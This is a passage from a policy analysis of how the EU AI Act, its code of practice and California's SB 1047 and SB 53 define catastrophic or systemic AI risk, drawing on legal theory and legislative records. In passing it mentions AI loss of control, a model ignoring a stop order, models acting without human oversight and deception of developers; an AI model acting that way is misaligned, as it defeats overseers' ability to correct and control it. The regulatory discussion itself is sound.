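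The American threshold, 10^26, is ten times higher. CSIS counts three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds, using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Developers often keep their computing figures secret, so the true numbers are probably higher.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so the two can come to cover different models. The drafters asked the Commission to update the threshold and to give companies a quick way to show that a model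 above it is not among the most advanced.

### What signatories must do

The code turns the Act's general duties into a sequence of steps. A company that signs it agrees to:

1. Write a safety framework and give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
2. Identify the systemic risks that come from its model.
3. Write scenarios for each risk, gather evidence, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm.
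4. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, allowing a margin for error.
5. Proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again.
6. Justify its decision in a report to the AI Office before release, and monitor the model afterwards.

Most of the narrowing happens in the second step. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Three of these resemble causes listed in SB 53 but are broader. The cyberattack category includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so, unlike SB 53, it covers attacks that people direct.

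To identify other systemic risks, the company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code suggests examples, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, public mental health and the welfare of animals ("non-human welfare"). The company must consider past incidents, information about similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then examines each risk's nature and sources, and decides which risks are systemic under the three conditions in Article 3.

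Much depends on the company's own judgment, as the example of the biased lending model shows. Discrimination is one of the code's examples of risks, so a signatory should consider it for the initial list. The company could then conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because older models are just as biased, and that it needs no further analysis. The AI Office can ask for the records behind this decision, but the code doesn't require the company to test for bias the way it requires tests of whether a model can help with weapons.

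For the four risks that the code names, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk they decide is systemic, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls this treatment of discrimination and similar harms a "fundamental rights gap". It describes the code as a compromise between participants who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal attention to harms already affecting vulnerable people. Covering those existing harms would have made costs harder for companies to predict. Hacker and colleagues doubt that the procedure for finding other risks will make up for leaving rights off the short list, since both companies and the AI Office are likely to concentrate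 on the four named risks.

A company that has not signed the code has the same legal duties as one that has. Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It could design a different process, but it has no agreed list of risks to start from and must justify its own.

Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act, but a signatory can rely on the code as evidence of compliance. A recital in the 2026 amending regulation states that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity, which would require the Commission to assume compliance unless it could show otherwise. This contradicts Hacker and colleagues, who write that signatories benefit from such a presumption. Under Article 55, only harmonised standards grant it. These are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's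 request. The amendments also require the Commission to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

### The "most advanced" condition

Hacker and colleagues also argue that the Act's own definition confuses what makes a risk systemic with the question of which companies should have duties. A less advanced model can do widespread damage too, and they cite image generators well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures.

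They consider three ways to read the requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities:

- The kind of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if frontier models gave attackers much more help than older ones.
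- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Writing text would be enough, so large-scale discrimination and false statements could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the last reading but conclude that the middle one is correct. The middle reading fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. In its guidelines, the Commission also assumes that high-impact capabilities are more than ordinary text or image generation. On this reading, the biased lending model would fall outside the definition if older models were equally biased, however much damage it did.

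The set of models that meet the condition also changes over time. When a better model appears, an older one may no longer be among the most advanced, even though its dangers and users haven't changed. If progress slowed and many models reached a similar level, it would be unclear which of them met the condition.

The code's drafters defend the limit. In their statement, they call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition, and ask the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. They are concerned that the duties would otherwise apply to hundreds of models. Hacker and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to cover only some companies, such as sparing small firms and giving everyone a clear rule, but they would put these limits in a test separate from the definition, much as the American laws do. That would address the drafters'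 concern about the number of models covered, but it would also require developers of frontier models to assess grave risks that older models share, which the present wording lets them leave out. Legislators have now dealt with the example of fake nude images through one of the new bans.

Hacker and colleagues raise a similar objection to the phrase "significant impact on the Union market". If it meant only economic effects, it could exclude serious discrimination or damage to democratic debate. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, has no such condition. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market is made up of a legal order that includes fundamental rights. The AI Act's text partly supports this reading because it lists effects on fundamental rights among the sources of market impact.

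### Calculating a risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues point out that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines provide a method for calculating risk. They write mainly about how the Act sorts AI systems into risk levels, but the same definition applies to general-purpose models.

Each part of the definition can be measured in more than one way. The probability, for example, depends on which event is counted. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million requests, the probability per request is tiny, but at 100 million requests a day it gives about 100 dangerous answers daily. A company could accurately report either figure.

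The word "combination" matters even more, because probability and severity can be combined in different ways. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths and another has a 50% chance of causing 20. Multiplying probability by severity gives ten expected deaths for both. A method that puts severity first would rank the model that might kill 1,000 people as more dangerous. Gasiola and colleagues favour the second method because they think it better fits the Act's protection of fundamental rights. They warn that if companies choose the method themselves, they may engage in "risk hacking", adjusting the calculation until a system falls into a lower category.

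The code reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, justify their criteria and give independent evaluators access to their models. But they may express a risk estimate as a score such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities and losses in euros. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore reach different conclusions while both complying with the code.

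### ESM3, a dangerous model outside the definition

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies the European definitions to a biological model. ESM3 works with proteins somewhat as a chatbot works with text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This can help scientists design medicines, but it might also help someone design a pathogen. The smallest version is free to download, while the company EvolutionaryScale provides the larger ones through an online service with safety filters.

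To judge the danger, Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They find that ESM3 could make four of them easier. If it doubled the chance of success at each of those four, and the steps were independent, an attack would be sixteen times as likely to succeed, though that chance may still be very small. Their ratings are subjective, and no experiment has confirmed them. Qureshi and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which Peppin and others argue that current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

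Even if the danger is real, ESM3 must pass several tests before its provider has any duty to assess it.

| Test | Source | ESM3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Other software can build on the model | Article 3 | Passes |
| "Significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks | Article 3 | Unclear, because all its tasks concern proteins |
| More than 10^23 operations in training | Commission guidelines | Passes, with about 10^24 |
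| Generates language, or images or video from text | Commission guidelines | Fails |
| More than 10^25 operations, for the presumption of high-impact capabilities | Article 51 | Fails |

The language test matters most. The guidelines justify it by saying that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. They also give models of weather and physical systems as examples of models that are not general-purpose, and ESM3 is more like these than like a chatbot.

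The Act itself is less clear about whether protein models are general-purpose. Recital 98 suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The smallest version of ESM3, a protein model, has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it can't designate a protein model that falls outside that category.

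Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under its existing powers, and that it also remove the language test from its guidelines, which are not binding. They also suggest that legislators could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer, and the 2026 amendments did not make this change. Another option is to regulate such models through other laws, such as export controls or the proposed EU Biotech Act.

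California's SB 53 would not cover ESM3 either. Its much narrower definition of harm includes biological weapons, but training ESM3 took only about a hundredth of the computing operations at which the law begins to apply.

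## What legal theory predicts about precise and open-ended wording

The American definitions of AI harm rely largely on numbers and lists, while the European one relies mostly on words that need interpretation, such as "significant". Legal scholars call the first kind of wording a rule and the second a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, settles in advance what the law allows. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a court or regulator to decide that after someone has acted.

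Precision is different from breadth. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes "death of a person", which is broad but precise, while California's SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which is narrow but vague. Most definitions mix precise rules with open-ended standards, so predictions about rules and standards apply better to single terms than to whole laws.

### When a rule is worth writing

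As Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the difference is a matter of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and judges or regulators give a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem first. Standards usually cost more to use, because every company deciding what to do, and every judge reviewing what it did, has to work out what the standard requires. A rule is therefore worth writing if:

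> number of times people use it × saving each time > extra cost of writing it

Suppose California could replace "materially contribute" with an exact test, that the studies and hearings would cost $3 million, and that the test would save $60,000 in legal work each time someone applied it. The test would recover its cost after 50 uses. That might take centuries if it were used only in court cases about actual catastrophes, but six months if companies used it 100 times a year to decide whether to report an event. This difference in frequency favours precise rules for reporting duties and open-ended standards for liability after a disaster.

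Risk assessment is a harder case because companies consult the definition whenever they assess a model, even though catastrophes are rare. If seven companies each made four assessments a year, they would use the test 28 times annually, enough to repay its cost in under two years.

A rule can also improve conduct, a benefit not counted in the legal savings. Kaplow expects people's behaviour to match the law more closely when they can find out cheaply what it requires. If the exact test lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected benefit from that alone would be $10 million. But lawmakers would have to choose the right test, and they may not know enough to do so.

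*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of ignorance as a reason to start with general principles for frontier AI and make them more specific over time. It assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so it recommends that regulators and outside parties watch closely how companies apply the principles. The American state laws follow only part of this advice. All three let companies write their own safety frameworks, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, and the case for starting with principles is much weaker without close oversight.

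### Three tests of wording

A rule that is easy to apply can still produce bad results, so Diver judges wording by three qualities in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). Wording is transparent if the people it addresses all understand it the same way, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the lawmaker wanted.

Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The lawmaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver compares three ways to write this:

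| A person may not fly commercially | Transparent? | Accessible? | Congruent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After their sixtieth birthday | Yes | Yes | No, it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying |
| If they pose an "unreasonable risk of an accident" | No | It looks simple, but the judgment may require many separate inquiries | Only if people interpret "unreasonable" as the lawmaker intended |
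| If their age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on match an entry in a set of tables | Yes | No | Possibly |

The age limit is overinclusive because it grounds safe pilots, and underinclusive because it lets dangerous ones under 60 fly. AI definitions can have both faults. If SB 53 is meant to prevent disasters, its definition of catastrophic risk is underinclusive because it leaves out a cyberattack directed by a gang, even one that kills thousands. Its reporting duty may be overinclusive in places. If a model kept a warehouse robot moving after an order to stop, and the robot bruised a worker's hand, the developer would arguably have to report a critical safety incident.

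Diver argues that these errors persist when a standard replaces a rule, because mistakes in applying the law take the place of mistakes in writing it. A company subject to the EU AI Act, for example, might wrongly conclude that bias in its model has no "significant impact" and leave out a harm that the definition was meant to include. Diver also argues that a list of factors adds little transparency if the law doesn't define them or explain how much each one matters. The examples of systemic risks listed in Recital 110 have this weakness.

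Diver also suggests measuring these qualities by asking a sample of people to apply the wording to invented cases. Agreement among their answers measures transparency, agreement with the lawmaker's own answers measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. A researcher could ask compliance lawyers at AI companies to apply the American and European texts to several versions of the attack on the hospitals and power supply, then compare their answers.

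The best balance depends on the duty. Diver expects lawmakers to favour transparent wording for offences that are easy to hide, such as transporting dangerous chemicals unsafely. Many AI incidents are also easy to hide because they happen on a company's own computers. Diver expects lawmakers to care more about congruence for licences, because a licensing official has to predict future conduct in complicated circumstances. Deciding whether to release a model requires a similar prediction, although the company usually makes it rather than an official. Diver's reasoning therefore supports precise wording for incident reports and more open-ended wording for risk assessments.

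The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precise rules. Diver's article grew partly out of a report for the conference, but it concludes that the right degree of precision varies from one rule to another.

### How uncertainty changes the level of care

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that a vague standard can make companies either careless or overcautious. Their model assumes a company that wants to maximise its profit and is indifferent to risk. The same model underlies Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), the version that later scholars usually cite.

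Imagine a developer choosing between three testing programmes. If a court finds the programme inadequate, the developer must pay for all the harm that follows. The last three columns give its expected cost, in millions of dollars, including the programme itself:

| Programme | Cost of programme | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost: clear standard | Developer's cost: liability likely | Developer's cost: liability unlikely |
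|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 40 |
| Thorough | 40 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 65 | 50 |
| Exhaustive | 55 | 40 | 95 | 55 | 59 | 59 |

The thorough programme is best for society because its total cost is lowest. If the law clearly requires thorough testing, that programme is also the cheapest for the developer.

Now suppose the law requires only "reasonable" testing. In the "liability likely" column, the developer estimates a 90% chance that a court would find the basic programme inadequate, 50% for the thorough one and 10% for the exhaustive one. It chooses the exhaustive programme, because spending another $15 million greatly reduces its chance of paying for the harm. In the "liability unlikely" column, the probabilities are 30%, 20% and 10%. The developer chooses the basic programme, because it will probably escape liability whichever one it picks.

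Calfee and Craswell express the two incentives in a formula. Let x be the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) the expected harm and F(x) the probability that a court holds the company liable. L′ and F′ are the rates at which these rise as the company takes more risk. At the socially best level of risk, the company's gain from taking slightly more is:

> [1 − F(x)] × L′(x) − F′(x) × L(x)

The part before the minus sign is the extra harm the company expects other people to bear because a court might not hold it liable. The part after it is the increased chance of liability multiplied by the full amount of the harm. If the result is positive, the company takes too much risk, and if negative, too little. Companies may take too much or too little risk even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

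The effect of uncertainty also depends on how the law calculates damages. In this model, if a company pays only for the extra harm caused by falling short of the standard, uncertainty can lead it to take too little care but not too much. Calfee and Craswell also find that too little care is most likely when the best precautions would reduce the risk almost to zero, which may be true of many AI catastrophes. Risk-averse companies are more likely to take too much care under a rule of full damages.

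The incentive is even weaker for very large disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has, and clearer wording would not change that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, but a company that can pay only $20 billion expects to lose at most $200 million.

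The current AI laws impose fines, which don't have to match the harm. The maximum is roughly $1 million for one violation in California and $300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover in Europe. With the same 90%, 50% and 10% probabilities, the California fine would make the developer's expected costs $10.9 million, $40.5 million and $55.1 million, so the developer would choose the basic programme. The European fine would make them $280 million, $190 million and $85 million, so the developer would choose the exhaustive one. The same doubt about a word could therefore lead to too little care in California and too much in Europe. The contrast is probably smaller in practice, because a company may commit several violations, fear for its reputation or face a separate lawsuit from victims.

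Legal uncertainty can sometimes be useful. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, consider companies that face different costs of taking care. A clear standard leads many of them to take the same amount of care, even though society would benefit if those with lower costs took more. Under an uncertain standard, they take different amounts, because more care keeps reducing the chance of liability. Companies may also guess what is "reasonable" from their own circumstances, so one that finds testing cheap expects the law to require more of it. This argument is probably weaker for frontier AI, where a regulator could study the handful of covered companies individually.

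Large companies may still dislike uncertainty. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of a paper by the legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov, reports that uncertainty harms companies when enforcers concentrate on the largest departures from the law. In the paper, Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules, even ones that are otherwise less favourable to them.

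### When a number becomes a forecast

A developer can apply a casualty threshold exactly only after an event, even though a number seems like the most precise kind of wording. Before a release, the developer has to forecast casualties, so the same threshold works as a rule in reporting and as a standard in risk assessment.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) illustrates the work a forecast requires. It proposes breaking each danger into representative scenarios and separating the harm that would happen without AI from the extra harm AI makes possible. The developer would then use indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much its model changes the outcome.

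Estimates of how much risk a model adds can depend heavily on assumptions. Suppose 20 groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and a model would double that chance. The model would then add about two percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack. If each group's chance were one in 100,000 instead, the model would add only about 0.02 points. SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", but it doesn't specify whether 0.02 points would be material.

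Aviation regulators specify both the severity of a failure and how likely it is allowed to be. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the US limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. SB 53 specifies how severe a harm must be but not how likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes a company's definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, calling it "still vague" because the figures do not set a tolerance for specific risks.

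A severity threshold can also distort priorities. A one in 10,000 chance of 200 deaths means 0.02 expected deaths, while a one in 100 chance of 30 deaths means 0.3, which is 15 times more. Yet only the first danger could meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people, so a company following the definition closely would study that one. Legislators may have wanted this, since a single large disaster can do damage that many small ones do not.

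Forecasts also leave room for evasion. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that people devise schemes to get around simple commands. This is easier when they control what the law measures. A company can stop training a model just below 10^26 operations. It cannot make a disaster injure 49 people instead of 51, but it can choose the assumptions behind its forecast.

The most important assumption may be the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes developers who use different baselines to measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds compared with some alternative. If each company compares its new model with a rival's latest one, every release may seem to add very little while the total danger keeps growing. SB 53 partly prevents this, because its exclusion for public information doesn't count what other foundation models reveal. The EU definition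 probably leaves more room for this problem, since it depends on whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models, which encourages comparisons with older ones.

### Legal limits on vagueness

Under the US Constitution's void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, or that lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. The leading case on business regulation is the Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and a shop challenged the requirement before the village had enforced it. An appeals court found the wording too vague, but the Supreme Court upheld the requirement.

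As Rice explains in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, the decision set out a framework for deciding how clear the Constitution requires a particular law to be. Courts allow more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because businesses can study the law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. Courts also allow more vagueness when penalties are civil rather than criminal, and less when a law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech.

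Most of these factors favour the state AI laws, which impose civil penalties on large companies with legal departments. A company that challenged "materially contribute" before any enforcement would also have to show that the wording was vague in all its applications, unless the law restricted protected conduct. That would be difficult because the meaning is clear in some cases. The company's best argument might concern speech, since the laws require companies to publish information. A company in California also has fewer ways to get the wording clarified in advance, because no state agency has general power to issue rules under SB 53.

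EU law has a similar principle called legal certainty. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires laws to be clear and precise enough for people to foresee their effects, especially when breaking them can cost money. It accepts that general terms leave some doubt, and it expects businesses to take professional advice. A judge who found "significant impact" unclear would therefore be more likely to interpret it narrowly than to annul it. A company might have more success challenging a particular fine, because the Commission must show intention or negligence, which is harder when the company followed a plausible reading of an unclear term.

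These doctrines set a minimum level of clarity. A definition can satisfy them and still leave a company unsure what to test.

### Predictions and open questions

The theory leads to several predictions that evidence from AI companies, other industries and the courts could contradict.

| Subject | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Companies agree about countable terms after an event, but disagree about causation and about forecasts before a release | They produce similar forecasts, or disagree just as much about countable terms |
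| Testing | Companies test more for listed dangers than for dangers they must identify themselves | They test equally for both, or tested the same way before the law existed |
| Reporting | Precise reporting duties lead to more complete reports and fewer disputes | Companies often ignore precise duties, or report as well under vague ones |
| Care | Vague duties lead to too much care when penalties are large and likely, and too little when they are small or unlikely | The level of care does not change with the size or likelihood of penalties |
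| Evasion | Companies adjust the quantities they control, such as training operations, and the assumptions in their forecasts | Companies do not gather just below thresholds, and their forecasts do not favour release |
| Litigation | Disputes concern causation, oversight and materiality more than numbers of deaths or dollars | Most disputes concern the numbers |
| Lobbying | Large companies accept stricter duties in return for clearer ones | They consistently prefer vague duties to clear but stricter ones |

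Some of these predictions will be hard to test. A company that checks whether its AI models could help someone make biological weapons may do so because of the law, or because its staff were already worried about that risk. Comparing the same companies before and after a law takes effect would help more than comparing Europe with California, because their penalties, regulators and duties differ as well as their definitions.

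Theory also cannot provide the numbers needed to apply its formulas. No one knows how likely a court is to find a given testing programme inadequate, because courts have not yet interpreted these definitions. Calfee and Craswell acknowledge that very little is known about how changing a legal standard affects courts' decisions. They also assume that companies care only about profit, but some AI developers may take more care than the law requires because they fear the technology.

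Legal theory also cannot determine which harms a law should cover. Diver's test of congruence compares wording with a purpose the lawmaker has already chosen. A definition that omits biased lending models works as intended in a law meant to prevent mass deaths, but the same omission is a serious fault in a law meant to protect fundamental rights.

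## What legislators, companies and critics said about breadth

American legislators spent more than two years drafting these laws and deciding which harms to cover, while companies, trade associations and campaign groups wrote to them asking for changes. In California, committee staff publish an analysis of each bill that explains the amendments and reprints some of these letters. The records are good evidence of what people wanted and expected, but they can't show whether the expectations were right, because most date from before any of the laws was in force and many of the writers were trying to win votes.

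### Early drafts of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. His draft of March 2024 used the term "hazardous capability" for a model's ability to help cause certain harms. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) lists them:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
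- the same amount of damage from a model committing crimes by itself
- other threats of comparable severity

An ability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model, but it could count even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model.

Developers had to decide before training whether they could rule out a hazardous capability. A coalition of trade associations called this a catch-22, since no one can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Committee staff replied that developers could train a model without ruling out the capability if they took precautions. But the staff agreed that the duties were "arguably overly vague", partly because the word "reasonable" appeared in so many of them.

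The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but thought the definition too narrow. It wanted to delete the $500 million threshold because developers could hardly assess it in early tests. A tester might find that a model can break into a water company's computers but be unable to tell whether the damage would be $400 million or $600 million. The institute also wanted property damage from weapons to count. Legislators kept the threshold and left property damage out of the weapons clause, though SB 53 later included such damage.

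In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" and removed the "significantly more difficult" test. That test could have exempted harm from a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have stabbed them just as easily without it. In its place, the committee excluded harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". Staff called this solution imperfect because it would give AI developers some of the protection that federal law gives websites for what their users post, and because it did not address the possibility that the public information came from another advanced model.

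Other changes in June both widened and narrowed the definition. Cyberattacks and crimes by a model acting alone could now qualify by causing mass casualties, whatever the financial damage. But the model's crimes had to be serious or violent felonies, whereas the earlier draft had included any Penal Code violation that hurt someone or involved stealing or damaging property. The final bill partly reversed this by including any crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

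### The August amendments

Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are organisations that help to promote a bill. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the change from "enabled" to "materially enabled" using the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer would not be responsible if the criminal could have built a dangerous model just as easily from scratch. Calvin presented the new wording as a clarification of ordinary liability law. The wording also restored some of the comparison that the committee had removed in June, because a court would again have to ask what difference the model made.

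The August amendments also limited the exclusion for public information to what an ordinary person could reasonably find. This widened the definition, though the phrase "materially enabled" narrowed it. Calvin said a harm would still count if, for example, a model combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon.

| Draft | How it separated a model's danger from existing dangers | Weakness |
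|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | The harm must be significantly harder to cause without such a model | Could excuse a violent robot |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Excludes harm from publicly accessible information | Excludes obscure expert material and text from other AI models |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | The model must cause or "materially enable" the harm, and only information an ordinary person could find is excluded | Leaves "materially" undefined |
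| SB 53, September 2025 | Excludes information public in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model | Excludes obscure expert material again |

Companies cared more about the limit on suing before harm than about any of this wording. The June draft allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation. If a developer skipped its safety assessment and released a $100 million model, the state could have sought up to $10 million even if nothing went wrong. Under the August text, the state could seek civil penalties only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a violation before that point.

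### Anthropic's case for liability after a disaster

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024), the developer of Claude, argued that AI safety was too new for the state to prescribe methods. Its own safety framework was less than a year old and had taken months to write, but its first use on a product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic proposed that companies write their own plans and share liability if a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe.

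In the letter, Anthropic asked for only two changes to the definition of harm, which were to remove the "vague catch-all" for other grave harms and to exclude authorised American military and intelligence operations. It accepted mass casualties and $500 million in damage as the measure of a catastrophe.

Anthropic argued that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to prepare for dangers they didn't believe in, at their own peril. This freedom is also a weakness, because most of the danger would fall on other people. The least worried company would do the least testing, and after a very large disaster it could pay for only part of the harm. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the proposal, because it already had a safety framework, and a duty to write one would cost it less than it would cost a rival without one.

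Anthropic accepted liability under an open-ended standard, reasonable care, but opposed detailed requirements that would have made its duties clearer. This fits poorly with legal theory, which suggests that large companies accept stricter duties in return for clearer ones. The most likely explanation is the one Anthropic gave, that detailed requirements may be plainly wrong when a field is young.

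On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. The company thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still worried that courts could issue orders before any harm had occurred, and that auditors would have to judge compliance with vague language on reasonable care. The bill kept the catch-all and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

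SB 53 later had a 15-day deadline, no catch-all and an exclusion for lawful federal activity. All three match requests Anthropic made in July 2024, but other companies and associations were also lobbying, so the match doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter caused them.

### Other opponents, the sponsors and the veto

Most other opponents objected to the whole bill, so a narrower definition of harm could not have satisfied them. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that developers could not foresee and block every harmful use of their models by others. It wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association,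 dismissed the listed dangers as "speculative fiction". Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that leading AI researchers and company heads had publicly warned of the same dangers.

In Congress, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility and clarity on 19 August but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

Supporters cited the definition's narrowness in arguing for the bill. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee wrote that the bill's requirements were not onerous and would keep a model off the market only in extreme cases, such as an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. This was a fair description of the ban on release, but it was less true of the other duties, because a developer would have had to assess every covered model to find out whether it was an extreme case.

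In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of large models. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He did not object to the definition of critical harm, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The veto left the forecasts about the bill untested, including Andreessen Horowitz's prediction of lost investment and the sponsors' hope of safer models.

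Newsom signed SB 53 even though it did little to meet his objection to SB 1047's coverage, since neither bill's coverage depends on how people use a model. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested, though he could also point to a report that recommended more transparency, written by experts he had appointed after the veto.

### How SB 53 changed in the summer of 2025

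Two analyses of SB 53 by the committee that had rewritten SB 1047, dated 16 July and 11 September 2025, show how much the bill's definitions changed in eight weeks. The July analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) covers the bill as Wiener had amended it on 8 July. The September analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) covers an almost final version.

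| Part of the bill | July | September | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | Wider |
| Losses above $1 billion | Damage to rights in money or property | Damage to or loss of property, not counting falls in the value of shares | Narrower |
| Adding up harms | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident | Narrower |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Narrower |
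| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Mostly narrower |
| Exclusions | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, some harm involving other software | Narrower |
| Reporting stolen weights | Always | Only after death or bodily injury | Narrower |
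| Reporting loss of control | After death, injury or financial damage | Only after death or bodily injury | Narrower |
| Reporting deception of the developer | Always, outside tests meant to provoke it | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Narrower |

In July, the bill listed four "dangerous capabilities" separately and defined catastrophic risk as large-scale harm involving one of them. By September, legislators had moved the list into the definition itself, which made little difference, but they had also rewritten its contents. Removing the words "assist in" excluded most cyberattacks that people direct. The hospital attack that caused $1.4 billion in damage, which a gang directed throughout, would have met the July definition but doesn't meet the enacted one.

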